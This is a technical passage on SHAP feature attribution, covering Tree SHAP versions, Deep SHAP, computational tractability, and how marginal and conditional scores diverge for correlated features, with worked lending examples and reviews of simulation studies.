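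*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) introduces a faster way to compute the same path-dependent scores. It uses the fact that a feature's Shapley value is also its average contribution when every other feature is known with probability p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1. In the example, feature 1 adds 0.4 if feature 2 is unknown and 0.5 if it is known, so it adds 0.4 + 0.1p on average, and the mean of that over all p is again 0.45. For a real tree the expression is a longer polynomial in p, but evaluating it at eight fixed points was enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision. On twelve benchmark models, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as the old one on an ordinary processor. It also stayed accurate on trees deeper than 32 levels, where rounding errors in the old algorithm made the scores add up to the wrong total. Wettenstein and colleagues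 have merged the method into XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees.

### The version with background data

The other version of Tree SHAP uses the marginal value function and requires background data. It compares the input with one background row at a time. For each leaf, it identifies which features on the path must take the input's value to reach that leaf and which must take the background row's value. A feature that would pass with either value is ignored for that leaf.

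Say that a features must come from the input and b must come from the background row. The leaf then counts for exactly those coalitions that contain all of the first group and none of the second. With a leaf output of c, the Shapley values have a short formula:

$$\phi_j=\frac{c\,(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for the first group},\qquad \phi_j=-\frac{c\,a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for the second}$$

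The fraction is the chance that j is added at the point where adding it changes the result. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first complete proof of why the algorithm works.

In the example, a background row of (0, 0) requires both features to come from the input, so each gets half a point. With (0, 1), only feature 1 matters, so it gets the whole point. With (1, 0), feature 2 gets the whole point, and with (1, 1), neither feature gets anything. Averaging these credits, weighted by how common each row is, gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 for each feature.

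The running time is proportional to TLK, where K is the number of background rows, so the size of the background matters here as it does for Kernel SHAP. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids this extra time for CatBoost, a library whose trees apply the same test at every node on a given level. The method computes marginal scores for every leaf in advance from the whole training set, then looks them up.

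### Two trees for one function

The path-dependent scores for (1, 1) were 0.45 for feature 1 and, since the total is 0.6, 0.15 for feature 2. Yet the two features play identical roles in both the data and the function. If the tree tests feature 2 first, it still computes the same function, but the scores change places:

| Value function | v({1}) | v({2}) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
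| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Path-dependent, feature 1 tested first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 tested first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The middle columns show why the results differ. In a tree that tests feature 1 first, when only feature 1 is known, the calculation follows the branch where feature 1 is 1. The row counts below that point come only from matching rows, so they give the correct conditional probability, 0.8. When only feature 2 is known, the calculation splits 50–50 at the test on feature 1, even though a row with feature 2 equal to 1 has an 80% chance of having feature 1 equal to 1 too. Knowing a feature changes only the weights below its test, so the calculation gives a conditional value for the feature tested first and a marginal value for the other.

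The scores 0.45 and 0.15 are the exact Shapley values of the path-dependent game, and they satisfy all four of Shapley's properties. Symmetry doesn't require the scores to be equal, because the two features contribute differently in that game.

One of the original arguments for Tree SHAP was that it removes the influence of a feature's position in the tree. An earlier heuristic, by Saabas, went down the tree once and credited each feature with the change in expected output at its split. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this gives too little credit to features near the top when the model is an AND function, which requires several conditions at once. They claimed in 2019 that Tree SHAP treats all the features in such a function equally. This is true for independent features, where the path-dependent and marginal games coincide. But in one example with two dependent features, Tree SHAP gives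 one of them three times the credit of the other. Averaging over all orders of arrival doesn't remove the tree's own order, because that order is built into v(S).

Filom and colleagues built two trees that compute the same function of two features, yet path-dependent Tree SHAP ranks the features in opposite orders for at least 27% of the data points. They chose the data so that the trees' first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria, so training wouldn't clearly favor either tree. We calculate from their numbers that one of the points ranked differently gets scores of about −0.49 and −0.25 from one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 from the other. The marginal scores are about −0.395 and −0.345 for both trees. Filom and colleagues also show that more training data doesn't help, because the path-dependent game approaches neither the marginal game nor the conditional one.

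The four of them worked at Discover, an American financial company, and US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. A reason that depends on which of two equivalent trees the software happened to build is hard to defend. Some of this dependence may average out in a large ensemble. An equal mix of the two trees in the table would give both features 0.3. But an ensemble won't necessarily test each correlated feature first equally often.

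### Which version the shap library uses

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues described the path-dependent version of Tree SHAP as the default and feature independence as an option. The interventional (marginal) version later became the nominal default. Since release 0.47, the default has been "auto", which, according to the SHAP documentation, uses the marginal version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise.

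For the same prediction of the same model, one analyst can get SHAP values of 0.3 and 0.3 and another 0.45 and 0.15, depending on whether they passed a dataset to the explainer. Some users will also choose a version unintentionally, because the library can explain a classifier's output as a probability only in the marginal version. The path-dependent version explains an XGBoost classifier in log-odds, a less familiar scale.

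The default probably also explains a disagreement in the literature. Wettenstein and colleagues call the path-dependent version the most widely used in practice, while *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes Tree SHAP as typically computing marginal scores. Neither source gives usage figures. Readers of a chart labelled "Tree SHAP" need to know whether the explainer was given background data.

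### Corrected estimators for trees

The path-dependent version of Tree SHAP was meant to estimate conditional scores, so it is fair to judge it by how close it comes to them. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) evaluated it this way in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* and proposed two replacements.

Their Discrete estimator divides each continuous feature into ten bins and counts the matching rows. To find v({2}) in the example, it takes all rows with feature 2 equal to 1 and counts how many reach each leaf. This gives 0.8, the correct conditional value, whichever feature the tree tests first. But even with bins, too few rows match when many features are known.

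The Leaf estimator counts rows whose known features fall in the ranges that the leaf allows, rather than only rows that match the known values exactly. This gives it more rows to count but adds some bias. When the tree tests feature 1 first, the Leaf formula gives v({2}) as 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, and scores of about 0.39 and 0.21. Those scores are closer to 0.3 and 0.3 than Tree SHAP's, but they still depend on the order of the tests.

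Amoukou and colleagues compared the methods on a random forest trained on five Gaussian features with pairwise correlations of 0.7, where they could calculate the true conditional scores. The relative errors of the five scores summed to 3.31 on average for Tree SHAP and 0.90 for the Leaf estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. Tree SHAP did well when the features were independent and fell behind as the correlation rose. The Leaf estimator is much slower, since its running time is exponential in the depth of the tree. It took 64 seconds to explain 1,000 people from a census dataset, compared with 3.3 for Tree SHAP. It still seems worth the extra time for shallow trees and a few thousand predictions, if the user wants conditional scores.

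They also object to a common way of handling categories. Software often turns a variable such as occupation into several yes-or-no columns, and users then add up the columns' scores. The sum is generally not the Shapley value of occupation, because splitting one player into several changes the game, which can change the other variables' scores too. In their simulation, the scores changed sign in some cases. The correct procedure is to add all the columns of one variable to a coalition together.

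### Deep SHAP

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which builds scores for a whole neural network from the Shapley values of its small components. The network consists of layers of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum h of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to it, often max(0, h). The Shapley values of many components are easy to compute exactly. If a component has only one input, that input gets all the credit. For a function that takes the maximum of M inputs, Lundberg and Lee found a method with about M² steps.

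Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares a network's activity for the input with its activity for a baseline row. For a single unit with weighted sum h and non-linear function g, the most common rule gives input i the score

$$\phi_i=\frac{g(h)-g(h')}{h-h'}\;w_i\,(x_i-x_i')$$

where the primes mark values for the baseline. The fraction is the slope of a straight line between the two points on the curve of g. Deep SHAP runs the network forwards on the input and on the baseline, calculates this slope at every unit, and then multiplies slopes and weights backwards from the output to the features, as the chain rule does with derivatives. One backward pass scores all the features, and the scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs.

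The error comes from the linearisation. For example, a unit might compute max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2), with (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the baseline. The weighted sum goes from −2 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/3 and the features score 2/3 and 1/3. But setting only one feature to 1 leaves the output at 0, so the exact Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. The linearisation misses this interaction because it divides the credit by weight.

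*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) describes this step as an approximation. It also corrects a separate mistake in the 2017 version, which used the average input as its only baseline, the row-of-means shortcut again. The paper proves that averaging exact single-baseline scores over many background rows gives the marginal Shapley values. On small photographs, a single all-black baseline gave dark regions almost no credit, because a pixel equal to its baseline always scores zero. With 1,000 background images, dark regions that mattered received credit. Averaging doesn't remove the error from the linearisation, so the final scores can still be biased.

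There is little evidence on how large that bias is. Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared several rules with exact Shapley values for one function, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), on 100 random inputs. A rule that first divides a unit's inputs into two groups and computes exact Shapley values for the groups was much more accurate than the straight-line rule. This is a toy problem, and errors can accumulate or cancel in a network with many layers.

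Their larger test used a neural network that feeds into boosted trees, with 60 simulated features. They hid all the features, then restored them in order of score to see how quickly the predictions recovered. Deep SHAP did slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples, which they suspect was partly due to noise in the sampled scores. This test checks how well a method ranks features, but a method can rank them well even if its scores are far from the exact values. Chen and colleagues concluded in their 2022 survey that the existing shortcuts for deep networks were biased even as estimates of marginal scores, and that there were no such shortcuts for conditional scores.

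Deep SHAP is still useful when speed matters, since it needs few runs of the network and has no sampling noise for a fixed background. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends it to a series that mixes neural networks, trees and linear models. The method passes scores back through the series and uses the marginal version of Tree SHAP for the trees. For a single important prediction, it would be sensible to check Deep SHAP against Kernel SHAP with the same background and a large sample.

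### When exact scores are tractable

A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Whether computing SHAP values is tractable depends on the model, the distribution of the features and the value function.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, if the features are independent, computing exact SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, and no harder. It is at least as hard because the scores add up to the prediction minus the average, so anyone who has all the scores can work out the average. To see why it is no harder, suppose each feature takes its known value with probability p and a random value otherwise. The average output is then a polynomial in p, much like the one in Tree SHAP, and computing it for enough values of p gives the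 total of v(S) for each coalition size.

The average is easy to compute for a linear model. It is also easy for a tree, because the probability of reaching a leaf is a product of simple probabilities. It is intractable for logistic regression, and therefore for neural networks in general, because a single unit can be a logistic regression. Arenas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, extended the result that the scores are tractable for decision trees to a broader class of logical circuits. They also proved that even approximating the scores is intractable for some models.

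Dependence between features makes the conditional version much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that exact scores can be intractable even for linear regression when the features have simple dependencies. If the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They conclude that Tree SHAP can't be modified to compute exact conditional scores for decision trees in polynomial time unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The path-dependent weights therefore probably have no fast, exact replacement.

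Marginal scores for a tree remain tractable on the same rows, because the algorithm can treat each background row separately. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* systematically compares the tractability of different versions. It finds marginal scores tractable for several kinds of model, even under some distributions with dependent features, but intractable for many neural networks and some tree ensembles. If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, linearity allows the scores to be computed one tree at a time, but this doesn't work if the ensemble takes a majority vote.

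These results describe how the computation grows in the worst case and don't rule out exact answers for particular models, such as the neural networks in *Verified SHAP*.

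## Two correlated features in a linear model

A linear model with two features has only four coalitions, so we can work out every SHAP score by hand, without sampling error. If the features are correlated, a feature's marginal and conditional scores can still have opposite signs.

### Deriving both scores

Let the model be f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is r. The average prediction is 0, so v(∅) = 0. When both features are known, v({1, 2}) is the model's prediction. The two value functions can therefore differ only when exactly one feature is known.

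The marginal value function replaces the unknown feature with its overall average, 0. Then v({1}) = b₁x₁ and v({2}) = b₂x₂. Feature 1 contributes b₁x₁ whether it is added first or second, and feature 2 likewise contributes b₂x₂, so these are their scores regardless of the correlation.

The conditional value function uses what the known feature reveals. Among rows with a given x₁, the average of the second feature is rx₁. This gives

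$$v(\{1\})=b_1x_1+b_2\,r\,x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=b_2x_2+b_1\,r\,x_2$$

Each order of arrival has a weight of one half, so the score of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,v(\{1\})+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]=b_1x_1+\frac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)$$

We swap the subscripts to get the score for feature 2. Its correction has the same size as feature 1's but the opposite sign, so the two scores still add up to the prediction.

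Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, states the same formula and finds the correction term difficult to interpret. It is easier to understand through the order in which the features are added. If feature 1 comes first, its credit increases by b₂rx₁, the part of feature 2's contribution that feature 1 predicts. If feature 1 comes second, its credit decreases by b₁rx₂, the part of its own contribution that feature 2 already predicted. Each case occurs in half of the orders.

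### A score that changes sign

Suppose a lender's risk score is twice an applicant's credit card balance minus her credit limit, with both features measured in standard deviations from the average. People with high limits tend to have high balances, with a correlation of 0.9. One applicant is one standard deviation above average on both. Here b₁ = 2, b₂ = −1, r = 0.9 and x = (1, 1), so her risk score is 2 − 1 = 1.

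| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Balance | 2 | 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 |
| Limit | −1 | −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores are 2 for the balance and −1 for the limit. For the conditional scores, the balance adds 1.1 if it comes first and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.65. The limit adds 0.8 if it comes first and 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.35.

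The credit limit lowers the applicant's risk by one point in the marginal scores but raises it by about a third of a point in the conditional ones. The marginal score is negative because the model subtracts the limit. But if we know only that her limit is high, we should expect a high balance too, and the model gives the balance twice as much weight, so the conditional score is positive. If she asks whether her credit limit counted against her, the answer depends on which scores we use.

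For this applicant, the conditional scores are 2 − 1.5r and −1 + 1.5r, where r is the correlation between the features. The second score, which belongs to the limit, changes from negative to positive when r passes 2/3. At r = 1, both features score 0.5 because each one completely determines the other.

Chen and colleagues say that conditional scores tend to spread credit between correlated features. That happens here, but not for every row. If the model is x₁ + x₂ and the row is (1, −1), the marginal scores are 1 and −1, and with a correlation of 0.9 the conditional scores are 1.9 and −1.9, which are further apart. Such a row is very unusual, because a difference of 2 between these features is about 4.5 standard deviations. For the row (1, 1) in the same model, both methods give 1 and 1 at any correlation. How far the two methods' scores differ therefore depends on the coefficients and the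 row as well as the correlation.

The scores differ because the two value functions make different assumptions about what an unknown balance or limit would be. Sampling error isn't the cause, since Kernel SHAP would return about 2 and −1 in the lender's example however large its sample. Unrealistic combinations of values aren't the cause either, because a linear model's average output depends only on the average of each feature. In the 2021 version of their paper, Aas and colleagues nevertheless object to such combinations even for linear models.

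The derivation extends to any number of normally distributed features. Aas and colleagues show that for a linear model, the conditional v(S) is the prediction after replacing each unknown feature with its mean given the known ones, so each coalition needs only one run of the model. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) gives the resulting scores in matrix form:

$$\phi_j=\beta^{\top}D_j\,(x-\mu)$$

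Here β holds the coefficients, μ holds the means, and the matrix D_j depends only on how the features vary together. Once computed, the matrices work for every row of data and every linear model on the same features. With two features, the first row of D₁ is (1, −r/2) and the second is (r/2, 0), which reproduces the formula above.

If a model has several outputs, we can apply the formula to one output at a time. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that any rule with Shapley's four properties must score each output separately. The calculation doesn't use the correlation between outputs, although correlation between the inputs still changes the conditional scores.

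### How far the scores diverge in simulations

Aas and colleagues measured the divergence in simulations, reported first in a 2019 preprint and then in the published version. They changed only the step of Kernel SHAP that fills in unknown features, replacing the overall distribution with several estimates of the conditional one. They also evaluated every coalition, which avoided error from sampling them.

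The simulated features came from three distributions: a normal distribution, a skewed one with many extreme values, and one with two clusters. The models were a linear regression and a set of boosted trees fitted to a sum of step functions. The researchers tested all six combinations of distribution and model with three features, but only three combinations with ten features: normal features with each model, and skewed features with the trees. For each test, they used ten training sets of 2,000 rows and explained 100 new rows per set. The error is the average distance between an estimated score and the true conditional score, which they could calculate because they had chosen the distribution.

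In the linear test with three normal features, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent but was less accurate than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. All three coefficients in the test are about 1. Extending the derivation above to three features gives an average gap of only about 0.05 between marginal and conditional scores at that correlation, compared with a typical score of about 0.8. The alternatives do better even at this low correlation because they are very accurate on such simple data.

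The gap in that test peaks at about 0.33 when the correlation is near 0.65. It falls to about 0.11 at 0.98, the highest correlation tested, because nearly identical features with equal coefficients get nearly equal scores from either value function. Unequal coefficients can produce a much larger gap, so the linear test was a mild case. With two features and a correlation of 0.9, the average gap is about 0.16 if both coefficients are 1, and about 1.05 with the lender's coefficients of 2 and −1.

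The best replacement depended on how the features were distributed. Assuming a normal distribution worked best when the features were normal. When they formed two clusters, it was better to use actual training rows, weighted by their similarity to the known values. Few rows are similar when many features are known, so the researchers also combined the two methods, using the weighted rows for coalitions of up to three known features and the normal distribution for larger ones.

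They designed the skewed test with ten features to resemble real banking data. Its results were:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Normal distribution with adjusted feature shapes (Gaussian copula) | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows, then Gaussian copula | 0.236 |
| Similar rows, then normal distribution | 0.199 |

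The best combination has about a sixth of Kernel SHAP's error. Even the normal distribution, which describes skewed data poorly, cuts Kernel SHAP's error by about two thirds. A rough model of the dependence is therefore far better than none for estimating conditional scores.

Tree SHAP did no better than Kernel SHAP here, and it did worse when ten normally distributed features were highly correlated. Aas and colleagues found Tree SHAP's weak results in the three-feature tests surprising, but its path-dependent weights capture only part of the dependence, and capturing that part barely improved the estimates in this simulation.

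### What counts as an error

Aas and colleagues measured error in these simulations against conditional Shapley values. By that measure, the lender's marginal scores of 2 and −1 are each wrong by 1.35, though they are exact Shapley values of the marginal game. If Aas and colleagues had taken marginal scores as the truth, Kernel SHAP would have had almost no error. The best combined method would have had an error of roughly 1 or more in the skewed test, because its scores are close to the conditional ones and Kernel SHAP's are far from them.

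The simulations therefore give good evidence of how far the two targets diverge and which methods come closest to the conditional one. They don't show which target is right, and Rozenfeld, for one, argues for the marginal scores. The paper's preprint warned that Kernel SHAP "may give a completely wrong answer" when features are highly dependent. The published version says only that it may not give a correct one, and cites an argument that the choice between the two value functions depends on the application.

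### The mortgage example

Aas and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, with a model that predicts mortgage default. Its 28 features summarise a year of each customer's bank transactions, such as the mean, minimum and maximum of the daily checking balance. They trained the model, which has 50 boosted trees, on 12,696 rows and kept 1,921 for testing. Given one customer who defaulted and one who didn't, the model ranked the defaulter as riskier 88% of the time.

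The preprint divides the features into twelve groups and adds up the scores in each. For one customer, Kernel SHAP gave group 12 the most negative score, so it appeared to lower the predicted risk most. For the same customer, model and prediction, the best combined method from the simulations gave group 12 the most positive score.

The published version compares individual features for two customers. For one of them, the two methods give the variability of the credit card balance attributions with opposite signs. This feature is strongly correlated with others that describe the same account, just as the limit was correlated with the balance in the lender's example.

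The reversals are much more consistent with a difference between value functions than with sampling error. With 28 features there are about 268 million coalitions, so both sets of scores presumably contain some sampling error, but it would also affect features that are independent of the rest. In the preprint, two features that were almost independent of all the others got similar scores from both methods, while two that were correlated with others, one of them with many, got very different scores.

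Real data has no true scores to compare with, so Aas and colleagues checked whether the filled-in rows looked realistic. Kernel SHAP produced rows far outside the range of the training data. For instance, it can give a customer a minimum balance higher than her maximum. The researchers then measured the distance from each filled-in row to its ten nearest training rows, for three coalitions and a few customers. For two of the coalitions, the combined method's rows were typically closer than Kernel SHAP's. The distances differed little for the third, where the only known feature was nearly uncorrelated with the others.

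This is decent evidence that the combined method approximates the conditional distribution better, though it covers only three coalitions. It is weaker evidence that the customer's scores are accurate, and a lender would still have to decide whether it wants conditional scores.

### Grouping correlated features

Accurate conditional scores can still be hard to read. If ten correlated features share the credit for a large effect, each may get a small score, and none may appear in a chart of the most important features. The preprint's remedy is to group correlated features and present one score per group:

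1. Measure the rank correlation of every pair of features. This is high when two features tend to rise together or when one tends to fall as the other rises, even if the relationship isn't a straight line.
2. Merge the most strongly correlated features into groups, ignoring whether the correlation is positive or negative.
3. Compute each feature's score as usual and add up the scores in each group.

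Aas and colleagues recommend forming the groups once, from the training data or a large test set, so that explanations for different people use the same groups.

In the lender's example, the balance and the limit would form one group with a score of 1. The marginal and conditional scores each add up to 1, so the chart would no longer show the disagreement. It disappears completely only because the group contains every feature in the model. In the mortgage example, the scores for group 12 had opposite signs after grouping, so grouping did not remove the effect of correlations with features in other groups.

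Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) take the idea further in *groupShapley* and treat each group of features as a single player. Coalitions then contain whole groups, so there are far fewer of them. Twelve groups form 4,096 coalitions, compared with 268 million for 28 separate features. The researchers see no reason to prefer adding up the scores of individual features, which takes longer and generally doesn't give the groups' Shapley values.

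Adding up the feature scores in a group can give a different result from treating each group as a single player, even when all the features are independent. Suppose a prediction gains one point only if three features are all present, with two of them in one group and the third in another. Each feature scores a third of a point, so adding up the scores gives the first group two thirds. If the groups are the players, each gets half, because both are needed to gain the point.

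Jullum and colleagues prove that the approaches agree when the model is a sum of functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent. Each group's score is then its function's output minus that function's average. Marginal scores add up to the same number, so the choice of value function doesn't matter under these conditions either. Real data rarely meet both conditions. In simulations with ten normal features and a linear model, the two approaches diverged more as the correlation increased. They stayed close when features were correlated at 0.87 within groups but only weakly between groups, so it makes sense to put strongly correlated features in the same group.

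Features can also be grouped by meaning. Jullum and colleagues trained a model on car insurance data and divided its 23 features into personal information, track record and the car itself. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, the personal information lowered the predicted chance of a claim, while the track record and, to some extent, the car raised it. Three values are easier to read than 23, but the groups can still be correlated, and Jullum and colleagues note that there is no standard way to choose the groups.

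Grouping also hides differences within a group. The lender's chart would have a single bar of height 1 for balance and limit together, so the applicant could not tell that the model subtracts her credit limit.

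## Feature rankings under mild correlation, a 2026 simulation

Many people use SHAP less to explain single predictions than to rank features by their average absolute score over many rows. Cickovic and Serafino tested how reliable such rankings are when features are correlated. Their post, *Explainability in machine learning*, appeared in June 2026 on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff give their own views, not the Bank's. They concluded that popular explanation methods become unreliable once features are even mildly correlated. Their results are a good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives an outcome, but they are much weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model.

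### The experiment

Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. In the correlated dataset, the median absolute correlation between two features was about 0.20, and a smaller number of pairs had stronger correlations. The target in both datasets was a linear combination of the features plus noise, so the coefficients give a true ranking of the features.

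They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They explained every model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance (which shuffles one feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy) and partial dependence plots (which trace the average prediction as one feature changes). They then compared each method's feature ranking with the true one, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

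All the methods recovered the true ranking almost perfectly when the features were independent, but median agreement with it typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated. In some runs the agreement was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no importance moved up.

### Spearman's rank coefficient

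The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For n features without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_j is the number of places between feature j's positions in the two rankings. Suppose the true order of five features is A, B, C, D, E. If a method swaps A and B, two features are off by one place each, and the coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If it puts A last and leaves the others in order, A is off by four places and the rest by one. The squares add up to 20, so the coefficient is 0, although four of the five features are still in the right order relative to one another.

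The chart in the post covers the top ten features. In a ranking of ten, a coefficient of 0.8 means that a feature typically moves about two places, and a coefficient of 0.3 means that it typically moves between three and four.

Spearman's coefficient doesn't measure how far apart the features are in importance. Swapping two adjacent features lowers it by the same amount whether their true coefficients are 1.00 and 1.01 or 1 and 5. If the true coefficients are close together, a low score may reflect differences too small to matter.

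### What could scramble the ranking

For a linear model, the assumption that features are independent can't explain the poor rankings, although Cickovic and Serafino attribute them to it. A feature's marginal SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so the average absolute score depends only on the coefficient and the feature's spread, not on correlations. Permutation importance also doesn't depend on correlations, since *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that it equals the squared coefficient for a linear model with standardised features. A partial dependence plot of a linear model is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient.

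Dropping the independence assumption could actually make the ranking worse. Take a linear model with three standardised, normally distributed features. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C is independent of both. The formulas for two correlated features give these average absolute scores:

| Feature | Coefficient | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
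| B | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The marginal scores follow the coefficients exactly. The conditional scores put B ahead of C because B gets some of the credit for A, and Spearman's rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. Neither column contains any estimation error.

So something else must have lowered the agreement, at least for the linear regression if its ranking got worse too. The cause may be the features' scale, since a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 gets a larger average score than one with a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The near-perfect results for independent features suggest that their standard deviations were about equal. But a common way to create correlation is to add a shared component to several features, which also increases their standard deviations.

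Another is noise in the fitted coefficients. With 50,000 rows, standardised independent features and noise with a standard deviation of 1, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.0045. If every pair of the 50 features had a correlation of exactly 0.2, the standard error would be only 11% larger. Noise this small would hardly change a ranking unless the true coefficients were very close together.

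However, features with low pairwise correlations can still be strongly dependent. A feature that is the sum of 25 independent features with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them, but together they determine it completely. A regression could not estimate its coefficient separately from theirs. The median pairwise correlation doesn't show whether the 50 features contained a dependence like this, because it doesn't measure how well the other 49 predict each one.

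A third possibility is that the more flexible models divide credit between correlated features in ways the true process does not. A random forest considers only some of the features at each split, so when the important one is left out, the tree may use a correlated feature instead. In gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree chooses can get most of the credit for the signal it shares with others. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) derives a ratio of 1/(1 − r²) between the credit of that first feature and the credit of an equally relevant partner with correlation r. The ratio is 1.04 for a correlation of 0.2 and about 5.3 for 0.9. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and its derivation assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that a few strongly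 correlated pairs could distort the rankings far more than many pairs at 0.2.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In its simulation of a linear model with 2,000 rows, every method tested identified the important feature at a correlation of 0.2. At 0.8, methods that measure the effect of leaving a feature out gave the same feature much less importance. Cickovic and Serafino compared independent features with a single mixture of weak and strong correlations, so their results can't isolate the effect of the weak correlations.

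Flexible models also behave unpredictably on off-distribution points. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* found that permutation importance overstates the importance of correlated features in random forests and neural networks, because shuffling one of them forces the model to extrapolate. Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on similar points, so the independence assumption may well cause some of the error here.

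Finally, Cickovic and Serafino don't say which version of SHAP they ran. It could be marginal, conditional or, for the tree models, path-dependent. They describe conditional SHAP as largely impractical for routine use, which suggests they didn't use it.

The post lets a reader check only some of this:

| Possible cause | What the post provides |
|---|---|
| Unequal spreads | No spreads |
| Poorly estimated coefficients | Row count and pairwise correlations, but no noise level |
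| Nearly equal true coefficients | No coefficient sizes |
| Models that divide credit | Separate results for each model |
| Choice of SHAP version | No version and no code |

The separate results are useful because linear regression has the right form for this data. If its SHAP ranking agrees with the true coefficients as poorly as the random forest's does, then credit-splitting by flexible models can't be the main cause, and the fitted coefficients or the spreads are the first things to examine. Comparing the SHAP ranking with the fitted coefficients as well as the true ones would have answered much of the question with little extra work.

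### Faithful to the model, wrong about the data

Cickovic and Serafino worry that users can't identify which features are "genuinely driving a model's behaviour". But they judge feature rankings against the process that generated the data, and a fitted model can behave differently from that process.

Suppose default depends on the loan amount but not on the monthly repayment, and the two are almost perfectly correlated. A model that gives each feature half the weight predicts nearly as well as the true formula, and marginal SHAP will rank the two features about equally. This ranking is correct as a description of the model, which uses both features, but wrong as a description of what determines default. An applicant who asks why the model rejected her needs a description of the model, but that would mislead a regulator who wants to know what causes default.

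Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) show how much SHAP's feature rankings depend on the model in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, which Cickovic and Serafino cite. They trained four models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features and 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database. The models had similar accuracy, but SHAP ranked body mass index third for one, seventh for another and last for the other two. All four rankings could be faithful to their models, but at most one can match the true order, if a single true order exists.

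Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, make the distinction precise. Let ψ be a feature's importance in the population, φ its importance according to the fitted model, and φ̂ the estimate of φ that a method returns. Then

$$\psi-\hat\phi=(\psi-\phi)+(\phi-\hat\phi)$$

The first bracket is model error, which arises because the model differs from the true process. The second is estimation error, which includes the sampling error discussed in earlier sections. Cickovic and Serafino measured only the total. For linear regression with marginal SHAP, estimation error should be close to zero, so nearly all disagreement would come from the model or from SHAP and the true ranking measuring different things.

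Such a mismatch is easy to create because population importance has several definitions. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish a feature's predictive value alone, the value it adds when all the other features are known, and its Shapley share of the total predictive value. A feature that is predictive only because it correlates with another may have a large value by the first definition and none by the second. They therefore score each estimator against the quantity it targets.

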